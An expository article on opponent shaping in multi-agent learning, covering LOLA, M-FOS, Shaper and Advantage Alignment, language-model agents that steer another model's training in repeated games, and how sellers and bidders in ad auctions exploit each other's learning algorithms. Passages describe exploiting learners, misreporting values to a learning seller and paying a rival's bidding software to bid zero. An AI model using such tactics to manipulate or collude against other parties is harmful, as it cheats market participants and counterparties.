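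$$\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 \;+\; \eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2 .$$

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second multiplies what agent 1 gains from a change in the learner's parameters by agent 1's influence on the direction of that change. Differentiation also produces another term, for the effect of $\theta_1$ on $\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$. Foerster and colleagues dropped this term to concentrate on redirecting the learner.

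For a small example, let agent 1 choose a number $x$ and the learner a number $y$, with payoffs

$$V_1 = -\tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + y, \qquad V_2 = -\tfrac{1}{2}(y-x)^2 - x .$$

Agent 1 earns more when $x$ is near zero and $y$ is high. The learner earns more when $y$ is close to $x$, and loses when $x$ is high. If Agent 1 follows its ordinary gradient, $-x$, and the learner follows its own, $x - y$, they settle at $x = y = 0$ and each earns 0.

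When agent 1 uses LOLA with $\eta = 0.5$, it accounts for the learner's next step, which changes $y$ by $0.5(x-y)$. Each extra unit of $x$ therefore adds 0.5 to the next $y$, and each unit of $y$ is worth 1 to agent 1, so LOLA adds 0.5 to agent 1's gradient. The gradient becomes $-x + 0.5$, which is zero at $x = 0.5$, and the learner follows to $y = 0.5$. Agent 1 earns $-0.125 + 0.5 = 0.375$, while the learner's payoff falls from 0 to −0.5.

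The shaper loses at first. If it also uses a step size of 0.5, its first step takes $x$ to 0.25 while $y$ is still 0, and it loses about 0.03. After the second step, $y$ has begun to rise and the shaper is ahead. It still earns less than it could. The learner always ends up at $y = x$, so committing to $x = 1$ would earn agent 1 its Stackelberg value of 0.5. LOLA stops halfway, at $x = 0.5$, because it accounts for only the learner's next step, which closes half the gap between $y$ and $x$.

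Agent 1 needs the learner's parameters, payoffs and step size to calculate the extra term. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimates the parameters from the learner's past behaviour.

### How shaping leads to tit-for-tat

The main test was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Defecting gives a higher score in any single round, whatever the other player does. Each agent remembers the last round, so its policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

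Two naive learners ended up defecting and averaged −1.99 each. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.04 and usually learned tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. They learned to reciprocate without being instructed to. An agent gains when its opponent cooperates, so LOLA's extra term favours any behaviour that shifts the opponent's next learning step towards cooperation. Unconditional cooperation doesn't do this, because an opponent scores 0 by defecting against it and −1 by cooperating. Tit-for-tat does, because a player that keeps cooperating against it scores −1 a round, while one that keeps defecting soon scores −2.

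LOLA did better than a naive learner when the two played each other, averaging −1.28 to the learner's −1.54, but the learner still did better than it would have against another naive learner. Foerster and colleagues also tested an agent that anticipates LOLA's own learning steps. Anticipating them didn't help. The agent averaged −1.17 to LOLA's −1.14, and two ordinary LOLA agents would both have done better.

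The Coin Game tests the same dilemma with neural networks. Two agents move around a grid of nine squares and get 1 point for any coin they pick up, but if an agent takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. Naive learners took coins of either colour. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time when they could read each other's parameters, and about 60% when they had to estimate them. Taking coins regardless of colour gives 50%, so having to estimate the parameters removed roughly two thirds of the improvement.

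### When both agents expect the other to give way

LOLA assumes a naive opponent, so two LOLA agents model each other incorrectly. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", since each agent tries to shape the other without adapting to being shaped. In the example with $x$ and $y$, suppose that agent 2 always keeps $y$ at 0. LOLA still moves to $x = 0.5$, because it calculates agent 2's learning step instead of observing it, and agent 1 earns −0.125 when it could have earned 0. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces LOLA's failures to this assumption that the opponent will respond, and proposes a more stable method that restores the term Foerster and colleagues dropped.

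The failure leads to large losses in the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1, and the other gets −1. If both swerve they get 0, and if both go straight they get −100 each. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) found in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* that LOLA usually learns to go straight after a single update, which pushes most learning opponents into swerving. It scored 0.94 a round against a naive learner. Two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96 each, although they learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

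### Treating the opponent's learning as the game

Lu and colleagues proposed a method, M-FOS, that needs no formula for the opponent's learning. The shaper chooses a policy before each episode of the game, and the opponent updates itself after each episode by whatever rule it uses. In the simplest games, this sequence lasts for a hundred updates. Training then adjusts the shaper to increase its total reward over the whole sequence, and the opponent starts again from a random policy. The shaper can therefore learn to accept a loss in early episodes if the opponent's later behaviour makes up for it.

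M-FOS doesn't need the opponent's payoffs or update rule. In the simplest games it receives the opponent's current policy after each episode, but in the Coin Game it gets only past play. Training also requires an opponent that the shaper can restart repeatedly.

Lu and colleagues report these average payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma:

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
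| LOLA and naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS and naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The naive learner's score of −2.14 is worse than the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates, then alternates between defection and a policy that still gives the learner some reason to cooperate. The learner changes its policy only slightly after each episode, so it keeps responding to a policy that M-FOS has already abandoned.

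A faster opponent does better, but M-FOS still exploits it. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS against an opponent that sees M-FOS's next policy in advance and best-responds to it. M-FOS averaged −0.71 with a strategy close to zero-determinant extortion, which William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. Zero-determinant extortion enforces a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs, so the opponent gains by cooperating but the extortioner gains more.

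The result against LOLA is less solid. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS both with a genetic algorithm and with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and their main table reports the better of the two results. M-FOS exploited LOLA only when trained with the genetic algorithm. With PPO, M-FOS averaged −1.03 and LOLA −1.02, which is ordinary cooperation.

Two M-FOS agents also cooperate, mostly by playing tit-for-tat, after training that starts with naive opponents and gradually replaces them with copies of the shaper. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that M-FOS commonly exploits naive learners when it trains against them, and reaches reciprocity when it trains with another M-FOS agent. Testing a shaper against one type of partner therefore reveals little about how it will behave with another.

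In the game of Chicken, moving first matters. When M-FOS had to begin with a random policy, LOLA chose to go straight after its first update and earned 0.87, while M-FOS earned −0.94. When M-FOS could also choose its opening policy, it earned 0.5 and LOLA earned −1.5.

### Memory within and between episodes

M-FOS uses two neural networks, one to play and one to direct the other between episodes. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) replaced both with a single network called Shaper. Its memory carries over from one episode to the next and resets only when a new opponent arrives. The agent uses this memory within an episode to reward or punish recent moves, and across episodes to track how the opponent's behaviour changes with each update.

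Khan and colleagues tested Shaper in larger versions of the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies, where players move around a grid and cooperation takes a series of moves. (In matching pennies, one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin, and the other wins if they differ.) They compared it with M-FOS and the Good Shepherd, a simpler shaper without memory. Each pair of numbers is the shaper's reward per episode followed by the naive learner's.

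| Shaper's method | Coin Game | Grid prisoner's dilemma | Grid matching pennies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 4.63, −3.35 | 22.44, 21.49 | 0.14, −0.14 |
| M-FOS | 3.13, 2.27 | 15.49, 23.88 | 0.11, −0.11 |
| Good Shepherd | 5.44, −4.17 | 16.16, 24.35 | 0.00, 0.00 |

The Good Shepherd earned the most in the Coin Game, but Khan and colleagues conclude that the game is a poor test because simple strategies are enough to shape opponents in it. In the grid prisoner's dilemma, Shaper trained against naive learners but earned almost the same as they did. Both sides earned over 20, compared with 6 or 7 in games without a shaper. M-FOS and the Good Shepherd earned less than the learners they were shaping.

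### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues reduced opponent shaping to a small correction in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024). An action's advantage is how much more it earns in the long run than the agent's average in the same situation. Common reinforcement learning methods make actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage in round $t$, $A^1_t$, with

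$$A^{*}_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k\right)A^2_t .$$

The sum in brackets measures how well agent 1 has done recently, and $A^2_t$ is the opponent's advantage in the current round. The discount factor $\gamma$ gives less weight to older rounds, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and agent 1's advantages in the last two rounds were 2 and then 1. The sum is $0.81 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 1 = 2.52$. If an action now takes one point from agent 1 and gives one to the opponent, its corrected advantage is $-1 + 0.9 \times 2.52 = 1.27$, so training makes the action more likely. If the earlier advantages had been −2 and −1, the corrected value would be −3.27, and training would make the action less likely. The agent learns to return favours and to withhold them from an opponent that has treated it badly.

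The derivation assumes that every agent learns to maximize its own expected return, and that the opponent picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's long-run value to the opponent. Agent 1 needs the opponent's advantages during training, so it has to know or estimate the opponent's rewards. It doesn't need the opponent's parameters or any second derivatives.

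In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way behaved much like tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, they cooperated with copies of themselves and with an agent that always cooperates, and an agent that always defects could not exploit them. Duque and colleagues also prove that LOLA's update has a similar form under certain technical conditions, and that the correction vanishes when the agents are already at a Nash equilibrium. The correction therefore does not push agents out of an equilibrium, whether it is a good one or a bad one such as permanent mutual defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

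In February 2026, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues applied the method to a simulated economy in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*. Five companies and three investors interact over a hundred years. Companies can spend capital on reducing climate risk, which protects everyone, and investors choose which companies to fund. This looks like a social dilemma, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. But with the simulator's original settings, even investors that cared almost only about green behaviour hardly changed the outcome, so the team made spending on climate protection 70 times more effective.

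With this change, Advantage Alignment produced more total wealth than PPO, including versions of PPO with green incentives, and spread investment more evenly between companies. Agents trained to maximize everyone's combined reward fell behind once the economy had more than two companies and two investors.

The Advantage Alignment agents also spent the least on climate protection, although they reached the same final level of risk. Selfish agents in a social dilemma are expected to spend too little, but the PPO agents spent too much. The gain seems to have come mostly from better timing and from sharing the cost. All companies shared one set of parameters, all investors shared another, and training used every agent's advantages. The result is therefore much stronger evidence about what a designer can achieve by training a whole economy than about whether a single firm can influence its competitors.

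### Language models as shapers and as targets

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi brought opponent shaping to language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (October 2025). Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, and each move was a single token such as "C" or "D". After each 20-round episode, the opponent updated its weights with PPO, so it learned through ordinary training and not just by adapting to its prompt. The prompt contained the rules and the result of the last round.

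The shaper's prompt also held a running count of every outcome so far, and its own weights changed only after five episodes. It could thus observe the effects of several of its opponent's updates before its own training step. Each pair of models played 100 more games after training, with these average payoffs per round:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper, naive learner |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
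| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99, −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88, 2.86 |

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player that defects against a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. If both defect, each gets 1. The shaper's score of 3.96 means that it defected in nearly every round while its opponent kept cooperating. It reached that score by first cutting its cooperation sharply, then holding it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reducing it slowly to almost nothing.

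Shaping helped both sides in the stag hunt, where two hunters each get 4 if they hunt a stag together, but one who hunts it alone gets nothing. Naive learners settled for hares in 90% of the runs. With a shaper, every run ended with both players hunting stag. In the last game, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's own payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, and the shaper led the opponent to cooperate as well. Whether the opponent benefits therefore depends on what the shaper's designer rewards.

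The longer memory alone does not explain these results. A naive learner given a count of the current episode's outcomes gained nothing in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. It won 80% of the runs in chicken, but this result reversed completely when Garcia Segura and colleagues gave the opponent different letters for its two moves, which changed how often the untrained model swerved. The shaper won with either set of letters.

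The study covers one small model and games with two moves, and the models could not talk to each other. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) allowed conversation in one of three games. In another, two players divide items. Suppose there are ten hats and ten books. Each hat is worth 10 to Ann and 1 to Bob, and each book is worth 1 to Ann and 10 to Bob. Both players claim a number of each item, and if their claims for an item add up to more than ten, the game divides that item in proportion to the claims.

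| | Bob claims only books | Bob claims everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann claims only hats** | 100, 100 | 50, 105 |
| **Ann claims everything** | 105, 50 | 55, 55 |

Claiming everything always gives a player a higher payoff in a single round, yet both players lose if both do it. Piche and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning led several open language models to play greedily in all three games, even though the models had started out inclined to cooperate and were not rewarded for harming the other player. Advantage Alignment instead produced models that cooperated and punished greed. To make it practical for language models, Piche and colleagues estimated advantages by comparing several complete runs of the same game, and they sometimes had the model play against earlier versions of itself during training.

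### Adaptation through the prompt alone

A model that adapts only through its prompt is simpler to exploit than one that keeps training, because it reacts to a given history of moves in the same way in every conversation. An attacker can start as many new conversations as it likes and use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the sequence of moves that earns the highest reward.

Piche and colleagues, for example, tested agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort. The agents exploited it because it was too cooperative. Adapting through the prompt can also protect a model if its training has prepared it for greedy opponents. When Piche and colleagues froze an Advantage Alignment model and let a naive learner train against it, the learner failed to exploit it and became more cooperative.

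An agent can also shape its opponent's learning by adapting in context. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiment, the shaper's weights stayed fixed for 100 rounds at a time, and during those rounds it could respond to its opponent's learning only through the running count in its prompt.

Regret is an awkward measure for such models because it takes the rival's moves as given. In LOLA's prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns exactly 1 more than cooperating, whatever the rival plays. A player's regret therefore equals the number of rounds in which it cooperated, and a no-regret learner has to defect in almost every round. Against such a learner, M-FOS would have earned at most about −2 a round, but requiring no regret would also have ruled out the cooperation that two LOLA agents reach. Two agents playing tit-for-tat have the highest regret possible in this game and almost the best joint result.

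High regret is a clearer warning sign in matching pennies, where no cooperation is possible. The opponent in Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiment lost 0.99 a round. Heads and tails came up equally often, so it would have roughly broken even by always choosing the same one. Its regret was therefore about 1 per round, and PPO training had not protected it as a no-regret algorithm would have. The opponent's learning rate here was a tenth of its usual value, because at the usual rate even two naive learners had settled into predictable play.

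These figures are weak evidence about the regret of a model that adapts only through its prompt. Such a model has no update rule that guarantees low regret, and a good score in one game may not carry over to another game or a differently worded prompt. Changing the letters in the game of chicken had an effect even though the payoffs stayed the same, which is a reason for caution.

### From small games to markets

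Most of these experiments involve two players who meet repeatedly and have clear payoffs. LOLA and Advantage Alignment also use information that competitors in a market normally keep secret. When Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment in a negotiation game, they made both players' valuations public, because the method's access to the opponent's value estimates would otherwise have given it an unfair edge. A real bidder would have to estimate this information from its rivals' behaviour, as some bidding agents already try to do. LOLA's results in the Coin Game suggest that estimation can remove much of the benefit.

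A shaper's influence also depends on how much of the opponent's experience it supplies. Khan and colleagues point out that a shaper needs all the information that determines the opponent's next update, and their agent pools its memory across every game the opponent is learning from. In a market, a rival's next update depends on its dealings with many other parties. A small trader supplies very little of that experience and sees little of the rest, whereas a platform that runs every auction supplies nearly all of it.

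The need for restarts may be the largest obstacle. M-FOS and Shaper learn by watching a new opponent train from scratch, many times over, and a trading firm cannot reset its competitors. It would have to simulate how they learn and hope that the shaping still works on the real ones. Lu and colleagues suggest trading models and recommendation systems as future targets for M-FOS, but tested neither. The obstacle is much smaller when a rival uses public software or an open-weight model, because anyone can run copies and practise against them.

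## Ad auctions: sellers, bidders and the software that bids for them

An advertising platform is well placed to steer the programs that bid in its auctions. A platform that sets reserve prices from past bids is learning too, and bidders can steer it in return. Bidders can also steer one another, and an advertiser sometimes gains by giving false information to its own bidding software.

Bidding strategy depends on the auction format. The highest bidder wins in both first-price and second-price auctions. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. In a second-price auction, it pays the second-highest bid or the reserve price, whichever is higher. In a single second-price auction, a bidder can do no better than to bid what the item is worth to it, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. In a first-price auction, bidders shade their bids, meaning they bid less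 than the item is worth to them.

### Free items first, high prices later

Steering earns the seller more than it did in the 1,000 auctions if the item's value changes from round to round and the seller cannot see that value. In an example from Braverman and colleagues, the item is worth 1/4 to the buyer in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the remaining quarter, for an average of 1/2.

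Over 1,200 rounds, the best fixed price earns the seller 300. A price of 1/4 sells every time, a price of 1/2 sells half the time and a price of 1 sells a quarter of the time, so all three bring in an average of 1/4 a round.

Now suppose the buyer is a mean-based learner and can bid 0 or 1. A bid of 0 gets nothing. A bid of 1 gets the item, which is free for the first 600 rounds and costs 1 for the other 600. The learner keeps a separate running total for each value, since a bid that suits a valuable item may be too high for a less valuable one. After each round, it updates all three totals by adding what a bid of 1 would have earned at each value.

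| Value | Share of rounds | Total for bidding 1 after round 600 | Change per round after that | Learner stops buying | Seller collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 150 | −3/4 | after round 800 | 100 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 300 | −1/2 | never | 150 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 600 | 0 | never | 150 |

When the learner's value is 1/4, the total takes 200 rounds to fall from 150 to zero, and the learner then switches to bidding 0. When its value is 1/2, the total reaches zero only when the game ends. The seller collects 400, or $T/3$ in a game of $T$ rounds, compared with $T/4$ from the best fixed price.

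The item is worth 600 to the buyer over the whole game, and the seller collects all but 200 of that. The buyer keeps 150 of the 200, all from rounds when the item was free and worth 1. The other 50 is lost because the buyer goes without the item in the last 400 rounds whenever it is worth only 1/4. Whether steering hurts the buyer depends on the fixed price it replaces. A fixed price of 1/4 would have left the buyer with 300, a price of 1/2 with the same 150, and a price of 1 with nothing.

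The seller can collect nearly all 600 by offering more bids. Each bid has its own schedule, under which the seller first gives items away and later charges more than they are worth. Braverman and colleagues time the schedules so that the learner buys in every round, whatever the item's value, and ends with almost no gain. The seller can fix these schedules in advance, and the same ones work for any distribution of values. The calculation also applies to a population of advertisers who each have a fixed value and arrive one at a time at random, if the seller cannot tell them apart.

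Giving items away is risky for the seller, because it earns nothing for 600 rounds. If the advertiser ends the campaign before round 800, the seller will have earned less than it would have by charging a fixed price.

### When the buyer never overbids

The free-item plan works only if the buyer will bid 1 for an item worth 1/4 or 1/2. In ordinary first-price and second-price auctions, bidding above the item's value never beats bidding the value itself, so a bidding program can rule out such bids from the start. Braverman and colleagues show that this limits the seller but doesn't stop it from steering the buyer.

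In the second plan, the winner pays its bid, and the seller lowers the reserve price from 1/2 to 1/4 after the first 400 of 1,200 rounds. The buyer chooses among bids of 0, 1/4 and 1/2, and never bids more than the item is worth.

If the learner's value is 1/4, it buys at 1/4 once the reserve has fallen and pays 100 in total. If its value is 1/2, it first bids 1/2, because the price is slightly lower and gives it a reason to buy. It switches to 1/4 as soon as a bid of 1/4 starts winning, and its total payment is also 100.

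When its value is 1, the learner bids 1/2 until the end, although a bid of 1/4 would have won from round 400 on. By round 400, the higher bid has a running total of 200 and the lower bid has 0. After that, the higher bid earns 1/2 a round and the lower bid earns 3/4, so the lower bid catches up only in round 1,200. The learner pays 150 in those rounds, which brings the seller's revenue to 350, or $7T/24$.

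Braverman and colleagues prove that a linear program gives the most a seller can earn per round from a mean-based learner that never overbids. For each value $v_i$, let $q_i$ be its probability, $x_i$ the share of rounds in which the buyer gets the item at that value, and $u_i$ the buyer's average gain. The seller maximizes

$$\sum_i q_i\,(v_i x_i - u_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad u_i \ge (v_i - v_j)\,x_j \ \text{ for every lower value } v_j,$$

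where no $u_i$ is negative and every $x_i$ lies between 0 and 1. In the example, the buyer gets the item two thirds of the time at a value of 1/4 and always at the higher values. Its average gains are 0, 1/6 and 1/2, and the seller's revenue is 7/24.

In an auction where buyers report their values honestly, the constraint would be stricter, because $u_j$ would be added to its right-hand side. A buyer with a value of 1 could then gain 2/3 a round by imitating a buyer with a value of 1/2, who starts at the high bid and switches to the low one. The seller would have to let the buyer keep that much, which would cost an extra 1/6 in a quarter of the rounds, or 1/24 on average, and bring revenue back down to exactly 1/4. The seller doesn't have to leave a no-regret learner the 2/3, because the learner compares its results only with fixed bids, and the buyer with a value of 1/2 changes bids partway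 through.

How much the seller gains depends on the distribution of values. For one family of distributions whose highest value is $H$, the best fixed price always earns 1, while the average value grows like $\ln H$. The best plan with a falling reserve earns revenue that grows like $\ln\ln H$. When $H is large enough, this plan can beat the fixed price by any factor, but it still earns far less than the average value.

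The falling reserve earns less than the free-item plan, but it is easier to imagine on a real platform because it looks like an ordinary first-price auction and the seller doesn't have to give up revenue at the start. In the example, it earns 1/4 a round for the first 400 rounds, the same as the best fixed price, and about 0.31 a round after that. Even if the advertiser leaves early, the seller has earned at least as much as the best fixed price would have.

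A bidder can avoid both kinds of steering with a better learning rule. Braverman and colleagues construct a no-regret rule that limits the seller to the revenue of the best fixed price. Zhao studies strategically robust bidding algorithms, which prevent a seller from averaging more revenue than the best one-shot auction would earn, however the seller varies the auction.

### Several buyers at once

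With a single buyer, a seller who wants the full value only has to sell in every round. With several buyers, the seller must also sell to whoever values the item most. The seller learns about their values only through their bids, so the buyers have to choose a different bid for each value.

In *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*, Cai, Weinberg and colleagues (2023) designed an auction that earns the seller nearly the item's full average value to the buyer who values it most. It works for any number of mean-based buyers whose values come from the same distribution.

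After some setup rounds, the game runs in many long phases, each with one intended bid for every possible value. In the first half of a phase, the seller runs a second-price auction that treats each intended bid as a report of the corresponding value. Honest reporting is best in such an auction, so the intended bid builds up the highest running total at each value. In the second half, the seller adds large surcharges that take back what the winners gained. The learners keep choosing the same bids because of their earlier totals. By the end of the phase, these totals have fallen enough for the learners to move to the bids intended for the next phase.

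Cai and colleagues call this auction "fairly impractical" and don't offer it as a guide for sellers. It requires buyers to overbid heavily, and a surcharge well above the item's value would be hard to overlook.

For several learning buyers who never overbid, they found no replacement for the linear program. Its natural extensions allow outcomes that no auction can produce, and a first-price auction with a falling reserve isn't always the seller's best choice. The set of achievable outcomes isn't convex, so an average of two achievable outcomes may be unachievable. The most a seller could earn from several such buyers in an ordinary-looking auction is therefore still unknown.

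### Teaching the seller to charge less

A seller who does not know what an item is worth to bidders can estimate it from their bids and set the reserve price accordingly. Honest bidding is best in a single second-price auction, but when the seller learns from bids in repeated auctions, high bids can cost bidders money later by raising the reserve price.

Suppose there is one bidder, whose value in each round is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The seller assumes that bids are honest and chooses the reserve $r$ that maximizes $r$ times the share of bids at or above $r$. If the bidder is honest, that reserve is 1/2, and the bidder buys half the time and gains 1/8 a round on average.

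If the bidder always bids half its value, the seller sees bids between 0 and 1/2 and sets the reserve at 1/4. The bidder still buys when its value is above 1/2, but now pays 1/4 each time, and its average gain doubles to 1/4. The seller's revenue falls from 1/4 a round to 1/8.

The bidder gets this gain only after the seller lowers the reserve from 1/2. Until then, the halved bids win nothing and the bidder gives up 1/8 a round. Afterwards it gains an extra 1/8 a round, so if the seller takes $n$ rounds to adjust, the bidder breaks even after $2n$ rounds in total.

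A bidder that discounts the future may therefore do better by bidding honestly. If each round is worth $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, and the seller waits $n$ rounds before changing the reserve, this trick is profitable only when $\gamma^n$ is greater than 1/2. For a bidder with $\gamma = 0.99$, $n$ can be at most 68. A seller who waits 100 rounds removes that bidder's reason to pretend, at least for this trick.

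In the general theory, the outcome also depends on how patient the buyer is. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2013) studies a seller who offers a price in each round to a buyer who anticipates how the seller will learn. It proves that the seller can learn to earn nearly as much per round as from an honest buyer, provided that the buyer values present purchases more than distant ones. It also proves that no pricing algorithm can guarantee this against a buyer who is as patient as the seller.

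Large advertisers seem to have an advantage over sellers because they take part in so many auctions a day that each of the next thousand is worth almost as much to them as the current one. But an advertiser whose bids are a small share of the seller's data has little influence on a reserve price that applies to everyone. The seller is most vulnerable when it sets a separate reserve price for each bidder.

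*Robust Stackelberg buyers in repeated auctions* (2019) studies how buyers should bid against a seller who first learns the distribution of their values and then exploits it. The paper gives simple bidding strategies that work with different amounts of information about the auction, and a way for buyers to calculate how much revealing their values costs them. *Learning in repeated auctions*, a 2020 survey by Nedelec, Calauzènes and Perchet, uses the reserve price in second-price auctions as a leading example of how bidders can manipulate a learning seller. All three researchers worked at the research laboratory of Criteo, a company that buys advertising space for its clients, so people in the industry know about the problem.

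### A bidding program that predicts the seller's updates

*Applying Opponent Modeling for Automatic Bidding in Online Repeated Auctions* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2024) turns this kind of manipulation into an algorithm. The seller in the paper uses a neural network called Myerson Net, named after Roger Myerson, the economist who worked out which one-shot auction earns the seller the most. The network converts each bid into a score. The bidder with the highest positive score wins and pays the lowest bid that would still have won. After each round, the network adjusts its scoring to raise revenue, treating the bids as honest.

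With two honest bidders whose values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, this seller ends up with a reserve of 1/2. It earns 5/12 a round, compared with 1/3 without a reserve, and each bidder gains 1/12.

The bidders can completely undo the seller's advantage. If both bid $(v+1)/4$ instead of their value $v$, all bids lie between 1/4 and 1/2. The seller concludes that no value is below 1/4 and lowers the reserve to 1/4, which excludes nobody. The seller's revenue falls back to 1/3 and each bidder's gain doubles to 1/6, the same as with no reserve. Neither bidder can do better by changing its bids while the other keeps bidding the same way.

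An ordinary learner won't find this strategy. Hu and colleagues prove that bidders who account only for the direct effect of their bids on their own payoff end up bidding honestly. To do better, a bidder has to consider how its bids will change the seller's network, which is the kind of reasoning LOLA introduced.

Their algorithm tests several small random changes to its bidding strategy. For each one, it lets a copy of the seller's network adjust to the bids the new strategy would produce, then calculates what the bidder would earn. It then shifts its strategy in the direction with the largest predicted gain. Hu and colleagues assume that rival bidders don't change their strategies, because predicting them without knowing their values led to large errors. The algorithm therefore mostly exploits the seller.

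The results below are the bidder's average gain per auction after 400 rounds of updates. The version of the new algorithm shown uses a neural network to choose bids and never bids above the item's value.

| Rivals | Ordinary reinforcement learning | LOLA | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One honest bidder | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| One bidder using $(v+1)/4$ | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Two honest bidders | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
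| One bidder using LOLA | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.31 |

Against one honest bidder, the algorithm gains 0.20, more than the 1/6 it would get if the seller had no reserve. The extra gain comes from how the seller scores bids. To increase competition, a revenue-maximizing seller favors bidders who seem to have low values. A bid of 0.5 scores 0 if the bidder's bids are spread between 0 and 1, but 0.5 if they are spread between 0 and 1/2. A bidder who pretends to have low values therefore faces a lower reserve and can also beat rivals who bid more.

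Hu and colleagues obtained these gains in simulations that favored the bidder. The seller announces its network's settings before each round, whereas an advertiser on a real platform would have to guess them from its own wins and losses. The simulated seller also does not try to defend itself and faces only two or three bidders. With a third bidder, the gain shrinks to 0.11.

### Rivals in a first-price auction

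A bidder can also exploit another bidder's learning while the auction rules stay fixed. First-price auctions have become common in online advertising. In *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions*, Rubinstein and Zhao (2024) asked what an optimizer can gain against a single mean-based learner in these auctions.

In a first-price auction, unlike in the three-action game, the optimizer cannot keep beating its Stackelberg value by a meaningful amount per round if the item's value to the learner is fixed and public. Any average gain above that value shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

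This is because low bids by the optimizer always make low bids more attractive to the learner. In any plan, the optimizer can replace every bid that would have lost with a bid of 0 without giving up anything in those rounds. The learner then sees more rounds in which a low bid wins, so it bids less in the future. After these replacements, the learner's best fixed bid is approximately 0. The plan is then worth no more than a commitment to the same mixture of bids, because the learner would have bid 0 against that commitment too.

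This argument fails when the learner's value changes from round to round and only the learner sees it. The optimizer gains only if the learner bids low, so the optimizer has to bid 0 often enough to make low bids worthwhile for the learner. The more the learner values the item, the more it loses when it is outbid, so the optimizer has to bid 0 more often to keep it bidding low. An optimizer that commits in advance must choose one mixture of bids for all the learner's values, but in a repeated auction the optimizer can start with a cautious mixture that works at every value and switch to a bolder one later.

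Rubinstein and Zhao construct a family of examples in which the item is always worth 1 to the optimizer. In the version with three possible values for the learner, those values are 2, 4 and 8, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Over 10,000 rounds, their plan works out as follows, ignoring errors that become negligible in long games.

| Rounds | Optimizer's bids | Learner bids 0 at values of | Optimizer earns at least |
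|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5,000 | 0 | 2, 4 and 8 | 0 |
| 5,001 to 5,714 | above 0 | 2, 4 and 8 | about 340 |
| 5,715 to 6,667 | above 0 | 2 and 4 | about 310 |
| 6,668 to 10,000 | above 0 | 2 | about 295 |

The learner wins ties, so the optimizer earns nothing in the first half. Meanwhile, the learner builds up a large total for bidding 0, which the optimizer then uses up. The total lasts longest when the item is worth little to the learner. Overall, the optimizer earns at least 945, compared with about 865 from the best commitment.

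That is an advantage of only 9%. Rubinstein and Zhao prove that the advantage can be arbitrarily large, but it grows with the number of times the learner's value can double, so the learner's values would have to range over many orders of magnitude before the optimizer earned several times its Stackelberg value. In these examples, the item is also always worth more to the learner than to the optimizer, and the optimizer knows the probabilities of the different values. The theorem shows that ordinary no-regret bidding is unsafe in first-price auctions with private values, but it gives little reason to expect large losses in a typical auction.

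A bidder could also pay its rival, as *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) discusses. Suppose an item in a second-price auction is worth 1 to Ann and 0.50 to Bob. If both bid honestly, Ann wins and pays 0.50. Her software now offers Bob's software 0.01 for every round in which it bids 0. Bob would lose anyway, so a bid of 0 now has the highest running total, and his program learns to choose it. Ann then pays nothing in the auction and, after paying Bob, saves 0.49 a round. The programs don't need to negotiate or understand each other, because Bob's program treats the payment like any other result.

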